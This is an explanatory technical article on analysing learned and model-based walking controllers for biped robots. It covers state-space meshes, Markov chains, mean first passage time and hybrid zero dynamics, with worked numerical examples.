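# Explaining learned walking controllers by extracting a mesh that can be analysed

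## What would it mean to explain a learned walking controller?

A walking controller is the program that computes, many times a second, how hard each motor of a legged robot should push. Engineers have long built these programs from the equations of the robot's mechanics, but increasingly they use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a computer simulates the robot, scores its motion and adjusts the controller to raise the score. The result is usually a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic operations whose many numerical weights come from training rather than from anyone's reasoning about balance. The robot may walk very well, but an engineer can't tell from reading the weights why it stays up or when it will fall.

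Learned walking controllers are now common. Research groups train most low-level walking controllers mainly in simulation, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a review by Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026). *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a widely used framework for legged robots. The networks are small by the standards of current AI, mostly below 10 million weights, but they are still hard to check. Frey and colleagues list verifying such controllers as an open problem, and see a substantial gap between what legged robots do in practice and what can be formally guaranteed about them.

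In *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sean Gillen and Katie Byl, roboticists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed one way to narrow that gap. Their long-term goal was to extract a mesh from a trained controller, which is a finite set of representative states, with known transitions between them, that people can inspect. Whether a mesh would explain the controller depends on what one wants explained, and this is easiest to see with a particular robot.

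### A policy for a five-link biped

Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, trained controllers for a simulated robot with five rigid links: a torso, two thighs, and two shins that end in points instead of feet. The robot moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. It weighs 70 kg, stands 1.6 m tall and has roughly human proportions. Two motors drive the hips and two drive the knees, each with at most 100 newton-metres of torque.

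Seven numbers specify the robot's position and posture: two coordinates for the top of the torso and five angles. The robot's next movement also depends on its current speeds, so the *state* consists of 14 numbers, seven positions and seven velocities. The *policy*, or controller, is the rule that maps the state to motor commands. In simulation, the policy reads the state every 0.008 seconds and sets four torques, which stay constant until the next reading. A full gait cycle, one step with each leg, lasts about half a second, or about 60 readings.

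In symbols, which here follow Gillen (2022), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning for Robotics with Control and Dynamical Systems Theory*, the policy π turns the state sₜ at reading t into an action aₜ, and the physics f turns both into the next state:

aₜ = π(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, η)

η stands for random events, such as an unexpected push. During training, the simulator computes a *reward* at every time step, and the sum of the rewards over one run is the *return*. Talele and Byl's reward was the robot's forward speed at that moment minus a small penalty for large torques, for as long as the robot had not fallen. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return.

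This reward has no terms for steps, legs or balance. Training produces a walk because walking is a good way to move forward quickly, and any other motion that was as fast would have received the same reward. The policy with the highest return in Talele and Byl's first series of training runs had a markedly lopsided gait.

### Why the motion resists analysis

Part of the difficulty comes from the robot itself and would remain with any controller, because the biped is *underactuated*. Tedrake's course notes *Underactuated Robotics* (2024) call a robot underactuated in a given state if there are accelerations that no motor command can produce. The biped can move in seven independent directions but has only four motors. Planting one foot on the ground removes two of those directions, which still leaves more directions than motors. The robot then pivots on the tip of its standing leg like an upside-down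 pendulum, and no motor acts at the pivot.

A fully actuated robot is easy to design a controller for if its dynamics are known, because feedback can cancel them and replace them with simpler ones. Tedrake remarks that the derivation would be no harder for a robot with 100 joints. This method does not work for an underactuated robot. To slow a forward fall, the biped has to move the parts it can command so that gravity and the next foothold slow it, so whether a torque is a good choice depends on what happens a good fraction of a second later.

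Then the foot lands. Westervelt, Grizzle and Koditschek (2001), in *Hybrid Zero Dynamics of Planar Biped Walkers*, model walking as two alternating kinds of event. While one leg swings, a differential equation describes a smooth motion. At touchdown a separate rule resets the state: the positions stay as they were, the velocities jump, and the legs exchange roles. A slight change of posture before touchdown changes when and how the foot strikes, and with it the velocities at which the next step begins. (The simulator that Talele and Byl used softens the contact, so there the velocities change very fast instead of instantly. For the analyst this is little relief.)

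The state space is also very large. Dividing the range of each of the 14 numbers into ten intervals and trying the policy once from every combination would take 10¹⁴ trials, or about three years of computing at a million trials a second. With twenty intervals it would take about 16,000 times longer. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The problem shrinks a little because the distance already travelled does not matter on flat ground and the height of a foot is known at the instant it makes contact, which leaves 12 independent numbers. It shrinks more because a robot under a working controller only ever visits a small part of the space, and the meshing procedure depends on this.

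### The function and the closed loop

Someone who asks why a robot walks as it does may be asking about the policy as a function. Why this knee torque in this state? Which measurements does it depend on, and how strongly? Or the question may concern the *closed loop*, the robot and its policy acting on each other over time. Substituting the policy into the physics gives a single rule for the two together:

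sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ), η)

Explaining the closed loop means working out whether the motion settles into a repeating gait, which pushes cause a fall, and how many steps the robot takes on average before it falls. An engineer trying to fix a limp may need to understand the function the controller computes, while someone who works next to the robot will mostly care about the closed loop.

In simple systems, answering one question also answers the other. Suppose the physics were linear, sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ, and the policy were a matrix W, so that aₜ = W sₜ. The closed loop would then be the matrix A + BW, and we could quickly compute its eigenvalues to find out whether every disturbance dies away. For a walking robot, this works only very near a gait that already repeats itself. A hard push takes the robot outside that region, where falls happen.

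Walking policies that are just matrices show how different the two questions are. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) trained such policies without neural networks. Its algorithm changes the entries of a matrix in random directions, runs the simulator with each version, and moves the matrix towards the versions that received more reward. The resulting policies did well on all the standard simulated locomotion tasks it tried, and on the humanoid they achieved the highest return reported up to then.

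A linear policy is about as easy to read as a controller can be. Each torque is a weighted sum of the measurements, so the knee torque's weight on torso lean, for example, is exactly how much that torque changes per degree of lean. Yet matrices of the same shape, trained on the same task from different random starting points, produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which recounts the same experiments, calls the gaits "rather peculiar" and suggests that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable walk.

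The humanoid's matrix has thousands of entries, arguably too many to read usefully, but even a small policy's weights can leave its behaviour unclear. The one-legged hopper that Gillen and Byl (2020) studied in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* has a policy with only 33 weights, which map 11 state numbers to three joint torques. Gillen and Byl still had to simulate the hopper to learn how long it would last under small random pushes. Over 2,500 runs, it took 85 steps on average before falling, with a standard deviation of 80. In their other study of that year, further training brought a simulated cheetah, also under a linear policy, to a gait that repeated every five time steps. Gillen and Byl found this out from the cheetah's motion, and it surprised them.

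An analysis can also reveal a great deal about when a robot falls without explaining the function its network computes. Talele and Byl estimated how long their biped's policies would keep it from falling under various pushes, and they did so without interpreting the networks' weights. They ran the policies, recorded the states the robot reached, and based their estimates on that record.

### The goal of a mesh-based policy

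Gillen and Byl's stated aim was to extract a mesh-based policy that is "both explainable and amenable to analysis" from a high-performing learned controller. They were concerned that learned controllers are "mostly black boxes" and that a high return in training does not establish that the robot will behave safely in all the states it will meet.

The humanoid task that Mania and colleagues used supports the second complaint. The simulator gives a bonus of 5 for every time step on which the robot has not fallen, so a humanoid that stands still for a full run of 1,000 steps scores close to 5,000. An earlier group had counted 2,500 as success. When the bonus was included, the random search found policies that just stood still, and the team had to remove the bonus during training.

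A policy that does walk can be just as misleading. On flat ground with no disturbances, the lopsided policy that won Talele and Byl's first series appeared never to fall. They then considered forward or backward pushes of 1,000 newtons lasting 0.008 seconds, with a 60 per cent chance of one in each gait cycle. Each push is so short that it would change the speed of a free 70 kg mass by only about 0.11 metres per second. Under these pushes the policy lasted about 32 steps on average, while a second policy, trained with pushes and the same reward formula, lasted about 10,467. This bears on Gillen and Byl's complaint because the first policy had the best return of its series, and that return did not indicate how soon it would fall when pushed.

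The obvious alternative to explaining a controller is to test it more, but counting falls does not identify the states from which the robot was bound to fall, however many runs are counted. Gillen asks whether a controller that survives 1,000 simulated runs should count as safe, and if not, how many runs would be enough. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 independent runs without a fall are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent per run. Showing that the rate is a hundred times lower takes about a hundred times as many runs.

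A mesh-based policy could in principle serve both kinds of explanation. It would have finitely many states, each with an action and a list of possible next states, which could include a fall. One could then justify an action by where it leads, and trace the sequences of states that end in a fall. This is an interpretation of the proposal, since Gillen and Byl state the goal in one sentence and do not define "explainable". They also did not attempt the extraction in that paper. They addressed the curse of dimensionality and left the black-box problem for later, and all their controllers were matrices, so there was no neural network to extract anything from.

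This kind of extraction is a form of *distillation*, in which a "student" controller learns to imitate a "teacher". Roboticists mostly use distillation for reasons other than readability. *SOLO* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) distilled a teacher that receives a perfect map of the simulated terrain into a student that has only a depth camera and the robot's own joint and motion sensors. The student controlled a real humanoid along a 1.5 km outdoor route in a single run, but it is also a neural network and no easier to read than its teacher.

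How closely the student matches the teacher is its *fidelity*. It can be measured on the function, by comparing the actions the two choose in the same state, or on the closed loop, by comparing the behaviour that results when each runs the robot. Sun and colleagues point out that the usual training method, which penalises the difference in actions at the current state, gives the same penalty to two actions that are equally far from the teacher's, even if their later consequences differ. When they also penalised disagreement at the next state, the student reached an average terrain level of about 5.5 in training, the ceiling of their scale, compared with about 5.1 for the usual method, which had stopped improving. A mesh used in place of a network would face this problem at every reading, because it replaces the robot's actual state with the nearest representative one and so takes an action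 meant for a slightly different posture. The error may be harmless in the middle of a swing, but an error of the same size just before the foot lands could make the robot fall.

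## How is a walking robot turned into a mesh and a Markov chain?

The mesh method grew out of research on machines much simpler than the five-link biped. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Katie Byl worked with Russ Tedrake on passive walkers, which have no motors and use gravity to walk down a gentle slope. On a perfectly even slope, a good passive walker settles into a gait that repeats exactly and, in theory, continues forever. On real ground, the slope varies a little at every footstep, so no two steps are quite alike. In an early set of slides, *Stability of passive dynamic walking on uneven terrain*, Byl and Tedrake therefore asked how stable a walker is, not just whether it is stable.

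If the variation in slope follows a bell curve, a change large enough to topple the walker will eventually come. A walker that is certain to fall is not strictly stable, but calling it unstable would be misleading if it takes a hundred thousand steps first. Physicists call such long-lasting but temporary states *metastable*. Diamond and the magnetic film of a tape recording, which slowly fades in storage, are examples. *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain* (Byl and Tedrake, 2008) applied the idea to walking, and Byl's doctoral thesis, *Metastable Legged-Robot Locomotion* (2008), developed it. A journal article, *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009), followed. Byl and Tedrake measure stability by the *mean first passage time* (MFPT), the expected number of steps before the robot falls.

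### The rimless wheel

The simplest walker that Byl and Tedrake analysed is a rimless wheel with eight massless spokes, each a metre long, around a heavy hub. It rolls downhill from one spoke to the next, rather like a person walking on stiff legs, gaining speed from the slope and losing some at every impact.

They recorded the wheel's motion only at the instants when a spoke stands exactly upright. Such an instant is a *Poincaré section*, a chosen point in the gait at which one records the state once per step. Since the angle is the same every time, the state shrinks from two numbers, angle and angular speed, to the speed ω alone. The physics then gives each speed from the one before:

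ωₙ₊₁² = ½ [ωₙ² + (2g/L)(1 − cos(22.5° + γ))] − (2g/L)(1 − cos(22.5° − γ))

In this formula, γ is the slope between two footholds, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of a spoke. The terms describe one step: the wheel speeds up as it tips over onto the next spoke, the impact halves the square of its speed, and rising over the new spoke slows it further. If the right-hand side is negative, the wheel never reaches the upright position again, which counts as a fall. On a constant slope of 8°, a wheel that starts with any forward speed approaches 1.21 radians per second.

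Byl and Tedrake then drew every slope at random from a bell curve with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°. To keep the calculation finite, they replaced the continuous range of speeds with 250 evenly spaced values and added one state for a wheel that has fallen. This is a mesh in its simplest form. For each speed, they calculated the next speed under 601 slopes, about 150,000 results in all, and weighted each result by the probability of its slope. When a result fell between two mesh speeds, they split its probability between them, which adds a little artificial noise.

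The result is a *Markov chain*, a system that moves among a finite set of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Entry Tᵢⱼ of its *transition matrix* T is the probability that a wheel in state i will be in state j one step later, so each row adds up to 1. State 1, the fallen state, is *absorbing*, which means it leads only to itself. A real robot might get up again, but that doesn't affect a count that stops at the first fall.

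### The expected number of steps

A smaller chain shows how the MFPT follows from the matrix. Suppose a robot has two walking states, A (steady) and B (stumbling), and a 10 per cent chance of being pushed in each step. From A, the robot moves to B if it is pushed and otherwise stays in A. From B, it falls if it is pushed and otherwise returns to A.

| From | To fallen | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
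| Fallen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The robot falls only when it is pushed twice in a row. In *Tractable Quantification of Metastability for Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, Saglam (2015) compares a chain of this shape to tossing a biased coin until it lands heads twice in a row.

Let m_A be the expected number of steps before a fall from A, counting the step in which the fall happens, and let m_B be the same for B. From either state the robot takes one step, and after that it can expect as many more as its new state allows:

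m_A = 1 + 0.9 m_A + 0.1 m_B

m_B = 1 + 0.9 m_A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.01 m_A = 1.1, so m_A = 110 and m_B = 100. Being in B instead of A shortens the robot's expected walk by only ten steps, because it recovers on the next step nine times out of ten.

A mesh with thousands of states needs thousands of such equations, all of the same form. For every walking state i, mᵢ equals 1 plus the sum of Tᵢⱼ mⱼ over all walking states j. Let T̂ be the transition matrix without the row and column of the fallen state, I the identity matrix and **1** a column of ones. The equations then become m = **1** + T̂m, which gives

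m = (I − T̂)⁻¹ **1**

Solving this takes a single calculation and gives an MFPT for every state in the mesh, so an engineer can see which states are dangerous.

Byl and Tedrake point out that mᵢ is also the expected return from state i if a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step until it falls. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate expected returns can therefore approximate the MFPT when the state space is too large to mesh, and potentially even on a real robot that nobody has modelled.

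### The metastable distribution

Robots are easier to compare by a single number than by a list of thousands. To derive that number, we can imagine many copies of the two-state robot, all starting in A, and count only those still walking after each step. Within a few steps, the proportions of survivors in the two states settle at about 90.8 per cent in A and 9.2 per cent in B. These proportions are the *metastable distribution* φ, the probability of each walking state for a robot that has walked for a long time without falling.

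From then on every step removes the same fraction of the survivors. Only robots in B can fall, and one in ten of them does, so about 0.92 per cent of the survivors fall at each step and 99.08 per cent carry on. In matrix terms,

φT̂ = λ₂φ

One step multiplies the distribution by λ₂ without changing its proportions, so λ₂ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. It is the second largest, because the absorbing state always contributes an eigenvalue λ₁ = 1. In the example, λ₂ is the larger solution of λ² − 0.9λ − 0.09 = 0, about 0.9908.

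A robot that survives each step with probability λ₂ falls at exactly the nth step with probability λ₂ⁿ⁻¹(1 − λ₂). The mean of this distribution is

MFPT = 1/(1 − λ₂)

which for the two-state robot is about 109.1 steps. Byl and Tedrake gave the formula as an approximation for λ₂ close to 1. Saglam proved that it is exactly the average of the individual values mᵢ weighted by φ. That average is φ(I − T̂)⁻¹**1**, and since φT̂ = λ₂φ and the entries of φ add up to 1, it reduces to 1/(1 − λ₂). The numbers agree: 90.8 per cent of 110 plus 9.2 per cent of 100 is 109.1.

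Saglam also derives the standard deviation of the number of steps, which is √λ₂/(1 − λ₂). For a robot that rarely falls, this is almost as large as the mean, so one run may last many times longer than the next even if the robot hasn't changed.

For the rimless wheel, Byl and Tedrake found λ₂ = 0.999998446, which corresponds to an MFPT of about 643,600 steps. The expected number of steps hardly depends on the starting speed, staying between roughly 641,000 and 644,000 across the whole range of speeds. This is because the next eigenvalue is λ₃ ≈ 0.5, so about half of the difference between one start and another disappears at each step. That value also matches the physics, since each impact halves the square of the speed. Most falls happen in a single step from one of the wheel's usual rolling speeds, rather than after a gradual slowdown over several steps.

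The eigenvalue formula is informative only if the robot settles into its metastable distribution long before it is likely to fall. Saglam measures this with a "memory constant", (1 − λ₂)/(1 − |λ₃|), which compares how long the starting state affects the motion with how long the robot walks. It is about 0.01 for the two-state robot and 0.000003 for the wheel. A value close to 1 means that a second pattern of motion dies out about as slowly as the main one, so the expected number of steps may depend strongly on where the robot starts. A large value can also have a harmless cause. When a motorised walker repeatedly crossed the same stretch of ground and settled into a cycle of several steps, Byl and Tedrake found a set of eigenvalues just below 1 in size. These reflect the walker's position in the cycle, which it keeps from lap to lap.

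Even when the memory constant is small, the average doesn't show which states are close to a fall. Saglam illustrates this with a traveller who moves at random among eight European cities, favouring the larger ones, until the tour ends in Istanbul. Paris has an imaginary population of a billion, so the traveller spends most days there, and the MFPT is 10,823 days. From Athens, whose only link is to Istanbul, the tour lasts about a day. From Kiev it lasts 2,121 days on average, but hardly any single tour is near that length, because the traveller usually goes straight to Istanbul and otherwise gets back to Paris, with about 10,800 days left on average. Similarly, a robot that has tripped is likely either to fall soon or to recover and walk for a long time.

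Computer arithmetic sets an upper limit on all these figures. Standard software cannot distinguish an eigenvalue from 1 if they differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁴, so an MFPT above about 10¹⁴ steps has no meaning. Saglam notes that a human-sized robot taking that many steps would travel around the world a million times.

### The compass gait

Byl and Tedrake's second machine, the *compass gait* walker, looks more like a biped. It has two straight legs hinged at the hip, like a pair of drawing compasses, and it too walks downhill without motors. On an average slope of 4°, its MFPT was about 180,000 steps when the standard deviation of the slope was 0.5°, and about 390 steps when it was 1°. Another compass walker, with different leg proportions and masses, had an MFPT of only about 20 steps when the standard deviation was 0.5°.

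Both walkers would walk forever on an even slope from a suitable starting state. An analysis of the repeating gait alone would class both as stable, although one lasts about 9,000 times longer than the other on slightly uneven ground. Byl and Tedrake also mapped the starting states from which the first walker never falls on an even slope. These states closely resembled the region of high MFPT on uneven ground, which kept its shape when the roughness doubled, even though the MFPT fell by a factor of more than 400.

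One version of the robot had a motor at the hip, pushed off with its trailing foot, and used the mesh to choose its next leg angle. It lasted about 76 steps on ground whose height varied from step to step with a standard deviation of 1 cm. When it was also given the height of the next foothold, it lasted about 12,000 steps.

### Meshing only the states a robot reaches

The wheel needed a one-dimensional grid. The compass gait's state has four numbers, two angles and two velocities. With a grid over all four, Byl and Tedrake could not make the mesh fine enough to capture very long MFPTs. They removed one number by simulating each recorded state briefly forwards or backwards in time, to the point where the line between the two feet had the average slope. No similar reduction would make a grid practical for the five-link biped, whose state has 14 numbers.

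Saglam, whose doctoral supervisor was Byl, instead built the mesh out of states that turn up in simulation. Talele (2020), in *Analyses and Robustness Quantification of Underactuated Biped Robot Locomotion*, applied the procedure to a five-link biped under random pushes. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a Poincaré section that the robot must keep passing through for as long as it has not fallen.
2. List a finite set of disturbances, including the case of no disturbance.
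3. Start the mesh with the fallen state and one or a few walking states.
4. Take a walking state from the mesh and simulate one step from it under every disturbance in turn.
5. If the robot falls, record a transition to the fallen state. If it reaches the section again, measure the distance from its new state to every point in the mesh. Add the new state to the mesh if all these distances exceed a fixed threshold. Otherwise, record a transition to the nearest existing point.
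6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no state in the mesh remains to simulate.

The threshold sets the *mesh resolution*, the distance below which two states count as the same. If the robot's reachable states lie in a bounded region, the procedure must end, because such a region can hold only finitely many points that are at least this far apart. One good starting state, such as the repeating gait under average conditions, is usually enough.

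Researchers have made different choices at several of these steps. Talele recorded the state just after the foot hit the ground. Saglam recorded it just before, to give the controller as long as possible to cancel the effects of the last disturbance. Gillen and Byl recorded it at the highest point of each hop of their one-legged hopper. They counted the hopper as fallen once its centre of mass dropped below 0.7 metres, while Talele counted a biped as fallen when any part of it other than its feet touched the ground. Talele considered 29 cases, one without a push and 28 with a single forward or backward push to the hip or the top of the torso, at various moments in the step. Gillen and Byl generated random pushes, increasing the number until two separate random sets gave meshes of the same size, which took about 100 pushes.

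The distance between states also has to be defined carefully, because a state mixes angles with angular velocities. Saglam divides each state variable by its standard deviation over all the points found so far, so that variables with a wide spread do not dominate the distance. Talele uses ordinary Euclidean distance but leaves out the horizontal position of the foot, which does not affect the next step.

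Moving each new state to the nearest mesh point is cruder than the interpolation that Byl and Tedrake used. In Saglam's experience, it works well, and more elaborate schemes use more memory and computing time for little gain in accuracy. Saglam checked the whole procedure on a rimless wheel, where a mesh of 252 states gave a mean first-passage time (MFPT) of 21 million steps and a regular grid gave 17.9 million.

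### From the map to the matrix

The six steps produce a deterministic map that gives exactly one next mesh point for each combination of mesh point and disturbance. The probabilities come from a separate *disturbance profile*, which assigns one to each disturbance. In one of Talele's profiles, for example, a step has an 80 per cent chance of no push, and the remaining 20 per cent is divided equally among the 28 pushes. The entry Tᵢⱼ of the transition matrix is the sum of the probabilities of all disturbances that take the robot from mesh point i to mesh point j.

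This separation saves a lot of computing because a new profile needs no new simulations. In the two-state example, lowering the chance of a push from 10 to 5 per cent changes four entries in the table and raises m_A from 110 to 420. With a real mesh, one can calculate in the same way what happens if backward pushes become more common, or if most of them come late in the step.

Saglam compares this with the direct method of repeatedly running the robot until it falls and averaging the number of steps. For a walker that lasts 10,000 steps on average, 10,000 runs would take 100 million simulated steps for each level of roughness. Saglam's coarsest mesh of the five-link biped had 372 states and needed only 372 simulations to give the MFPT for every level of roughness. One simulation per state was enough because a foot coming down towards low ground first passes through all the positions in which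 it would have met higher ground. This shortcut does not work for pushes, so Talele had to simulate each push separately for each of three reference gaits, among which the robot could later choose.

### Sorting states into boxes

Comparing every new state with every existing mesh point takes time that grows with the square of the mesh size. Saglam's finest mesh had 77,329 states, and just comparing each pair once would take about three billion distance calculations. Saglam reduces the work by comparing a new state only with mesh points that the robot reached on the same slope, though this can make the mesh somewhat larger.

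Gillen and Byl avoid the comparisons altogether with what they call *box meshing*. They divide the state space in advance into boxes of side d and give each state s a key, which they obtain by rounding each of its numbers to the nearest multiple of d:

key = round(s/d) · d

With d = 0.1, the states (0.52, −1.27) and (0.48, −1.31) both have the key (0.5, −1.3) and count as the same mesh point. The program stores only the boxes in which a state has occurred, using a hash table, a data structure that finds an entry from its key without searching through the others. The time to check whether a state is new therefore stays short and roughly constant as the mesh grows, and the time to build the mesh is proportional to its size. For the hopper, Gillen and Byl first rescaled every number by its mean and standard deviation during training, which serves the same purpose as Saglam's normalised distance.

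Gillen and Byl concede that the gain would have been minor in the earlier meshing work, where simulation took most of the time. It matters when the states are already available and someone needs to find quickly how large a mesh they would fill, perhaps thousands of times while training a policy.

The choice of method also affects which states count as the same. Box meshing separates two almost identical states if a box wall lies between them, and it merges states in opposite corners of the same box. The hopper's state has 11 numbers, so those corners are √11, or about 3.3, box widths apart. A distance threshold has no walls, but its mesh depends on the order in which the states appear. A box size of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.1 therefore give different resolutions, and mesh sizes from the two methods are not directly comparable.

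### Mesh dimension

All of this is practical only if the mesh does not grow too fast as its resolution becomes finer. If points cover a line at a certain spacing, halving the spacing doubles their number. On a square it takes four times as many points, and in a cube eight times as many. In general the number of points N depends on the spacing d as

N ∝ d⁻ⁿ

where n is the dimension of the set. A plot of N against d on logarithmic scales is then a straight line with slope −n, so one can measure the dimension of an unfamiliar set by meshing it at several resolutions.

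The result need not be a whole number. Talele illustrates this with the Koch curve, a jagged line made by replacing every straight segment with four segments a third as long, and repeating this without end. Covering the curve at a spacing three times finer takes four times as many points, so 3ⁿ = 4 and n = log 4/log 3, or about 1.26. The curve fills more space than a smooth line but less than a surface.

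The *mesh dimension* of a robot is the same exponent, measured on the mesh of the states it reaches. Talele's biped, following trajectories in which only one foot supports it at a time, needed 779 mesh points at a threshold of 0.6 and 6,089 at a threshold of 0.3. From these and three thresholds in between, Talele estimated a dimension of about 3.1. If the robot's states had filled all 14 dimensions, halving the threshold would have multiplied the number of mesh points by 2¹⁴ = 16,384, to nearly 13 million. Building the finest mesh took about 530,000 simulated steps (6,089 points × 29 disturbances × 3 reference gaits), which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

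The estimate of 3.1 is rough because the largest threshold is only twice the smallest and the points do not lie close to a line. The slope between neighbouring thresholds varies from about 1 to more than 6. Gaits that begin each step with both feet on the ground gave a similar estimate of 2.95. Both estimates are so far below 14 that even a large error would not change the practical conclusion for this robot.

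Saglam explains why the dimension is so low using a biped with two massless legs and one motor at the hip. Its state consists of two angles and their velocities. If the controller brings the legs to the same fixed angle immediately after every impact and holds them there, two of these four numbers are the same at every step, and the biped moves exactly like a rimless wheel.

The five-link biped has five angles and four motors. If its controller keeps four of the angles on a planned course, only one angle and its velocity remain free, so the states in which the foot lands lie close to a two-dimensional surface. They are not exactly on it because the controller cannot always finish correcting before the foot lands. A push late in the step leaves very little time for correction, which probably also explains why Talele's dimension estimates are nearer to three than to two.

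## What does hybrid zero dynamics add to the analysis of walking?

*Hybrid zero dynamics* (HZD) is a design method that fixes how many dimensions a walking robot's motion fills before the robot is simulated. With a mesh, an engineer learns this only after simulation. In HZD, the controller forces the robot's joints to follow prescribed relations, which confines the motion to a low-dimensional surface, and the designer can write down the equations of motion on that surface. In control theory, "zero dynamics" means the motion that remains when feedback holds certain errors at zero. "Hybrid" refers to the mixture of smooth swings and sudden impacts in walking.

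Many walking controllers use simplified models, such as a pendulum with massless legs, whose motion only resembles the robot's. Grizzle and Chevallereau stress in *Virtual Constraints and Hybrid Zero Dynamics for Realizing Underactuated Bipedal Locomotion* that HZD involves no such approximation. Every motion of the small system HZD describes is also a motion of the full model.

The five-link biped that Saglam meshed is a convenient example. It weighs 32 kg and takes its dimensions from RABBIT, a French research robot. Saglam's model treats the standing foot as a fixed pivot, so it needs no coordinates for the robot's position. Its state consists of five angles and their velocities, or ten numbers, compared with 14 in Talele and Byl's simulator. Both models have four motors in the same places.

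### Virtual constraints

An HZD controller makes the planned joint angles depend on how far the robot has progressed through the step. It measures this progress with a *phase variable* θ, which must increase throughout the step. The simplest way to specify a gait is to plan each joint's angle as a function of time, but then if someone held the robot still for a second mid-step, the plan would keep advancing and the robot would have to rush to catch up when released.

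For the five-link biped, θ is the angle of the straight line between the hip and the standing foot:

θ = −(q₁ + ½q₃ + q₅)

Here q₅ is the lean of the torso, q₁ is the angle between the torso and the thigh of the standing leg, and q₃ is the angle of that leg's knee. Adding q₅ and q₁ gives the direction of the thigh. Adding half of q₃ then gives the direction from the hip to the foot, because the thigh and shin are equally long. The minus sign makes θ increase as the robot moves forward.

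A function h_d(θ) then gives a target for each of the four motorised joints. If h₀(q) stands for their actual angles, the errors are

y = h₀(q) − h_d(θ)

The requirement y = 0 is a *virtual constraint*. It acts like a mechanical linkage that ties the movement of the hips and knees to the forward motion of the body, but it exists only in software, so an engineer can change it without modifying the robot's hardware.

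In *Quantifying and Optimizing Robustness of Bipedal Walking Gaits on Rough Terrain*, Saglam and Byl (2015) describe each target by a Bézier polynomial of degree six, a smooth curve with seven coefficients. They rescale θ to measure progress through a normal step from 0 to 1. The first and last coefficients are the joint's angles at the start and end of the step. In one of their controllers, the standing hip's curve runs from 3.62 to 3.03 radians and the swinging hip's from 3.03 to 3.62. A reader can see from these coefficients, but could not see from a neural network's weights, that each leg starts a step at the angle where the other has just finished.

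### Feedback and the motion that remains

The controller also has to make the joints obey. Differentiating y twice with respect to time brings in the motor torques u:

ÿ = a(x) + A(q)u

The term a(x) contains the effects of gravity and of the robot's own motion in state x, and the four-by-four matrix A(q) describes how strongly each torque affects each error. The controller chooses

u = A(q)⁻¹(−a(x) − K_P y − K_D ẏ)

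which cancels a(x) and leaves

ÿ + K_D ẏ + K_P y = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring, so the errors decay. The cancellation that works for all of a fully actuated robot's angles works here for four of the five. Calculating a(x) and A(q) requires an accurate model of the robot. The designer must also check that A(q) has an inverse, because a virtual constraint could require a motion that the motors can't produce.

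Once y and ẏ are zero, θ and its velocity determine the rest of the state. This is the two-dimensional surface near which the biped's mesh points lie, and its name is the *zero dynamics manifold*. Grizzle and Chevallereau describe the motion on it with θ and σ, where σ is the angular momentum about the standing foot:

θ̇ = κ₁(θ)σ

σ̇ = κ₂(θ)

The second equation is simple because no motor acts at the foot. Torques inside the robot cannot change its angular momentum about the pivot, so only gravity does. Gravity's turning effect depends on how far the centre of mass is in front of or behind the foot. The virtual constraints fix the posture for each θ, so this distance depends only on θ.

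From the two equations it follows that

d(σ²/2)/dθ = κ₂(θ)/κ₁(θ)

The right-hand side does not contain the speed, so σ²/2 changes by the same amount W over a whole swing whether the robot walks quickly or slowly.

### The impact condition

The jump in velocities at touchdown could move the robot's state off the surface even if it was exactly on it just before. The controller would then have new errors to correct at the start of every step. HZD prevents this by requiring a design in which the jump takes every state on the surface at touchdown to another state on the surface.

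This means that each joint's planned angle at the start of a step must match the posture in which the previous step ended, with the legs exchanged, and the angle's planned rate of change must match the joint's velocity after the impact. Saglam and Byl satisfy both conditions by calculating two of each joint's seven coefficients from the other five, which leaves 20 of the 28 coefficients free.

For a robot with one motor too few, the condition only has to be checked at one walking speed. Grizzle and Chevallereau note that if one motion on the surface satisfies it, all of them do. This is because the velocities after an impact are proportional to those before it. If the robot lands twice as fast in the same posture, all its joints leave the impact twice as fast, so they still move in the planned proportions.

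The impact also multiplies the angular momentum by a constant δ, which is less than 1 if the centre of mass is moving downwards when the foot lands. It usually is when the walker vaults over a fairly stiff leg.

### The stability test

Let ζ be the value of σ²/2 just before touchdown. The impact multiplies it by δ², and the next swing adds W:

ζₙ₊₁ = δ²ζₙ + W

On a constant slope, the rimless wheel obeys a formula of the same form, with ½ in place of δ². The virtual constraints make a robot with knees, a torso and four motors mathematically as simple as that wheel.

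The gait repeats when ζ* = W/(1 − δ²), and each step multiplies any deviation from this value by δ². For example, if δ² = 0.6 and W = 40, then ζ* = 100, and a robot that lands with ζ = 130 will land with 118 after one step and 110.8 after two. The robot must also have enough momentum after each impact to carry its body over the standing foot. If this takes 50 units, 0.6ζ must exceed 50, so a robot that lands with ζ below about 83 does not complete the next step.

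Grizzle and Chevallereau present a theorem that extends the result to the full robot. If the feedback removes errors fast enough, the gait is locally exponentially stable in the full model exactly when it is locally exponentially stable on the one-dimensional map. This means that small enough deviations from the gait shrink by at least a fixed proportion in each unit of time. The designer can therefore test the stability of a ten-dimensional system by checking only that δ² lies between 0 and 1 and that the repeating gait carries the body over the foot.

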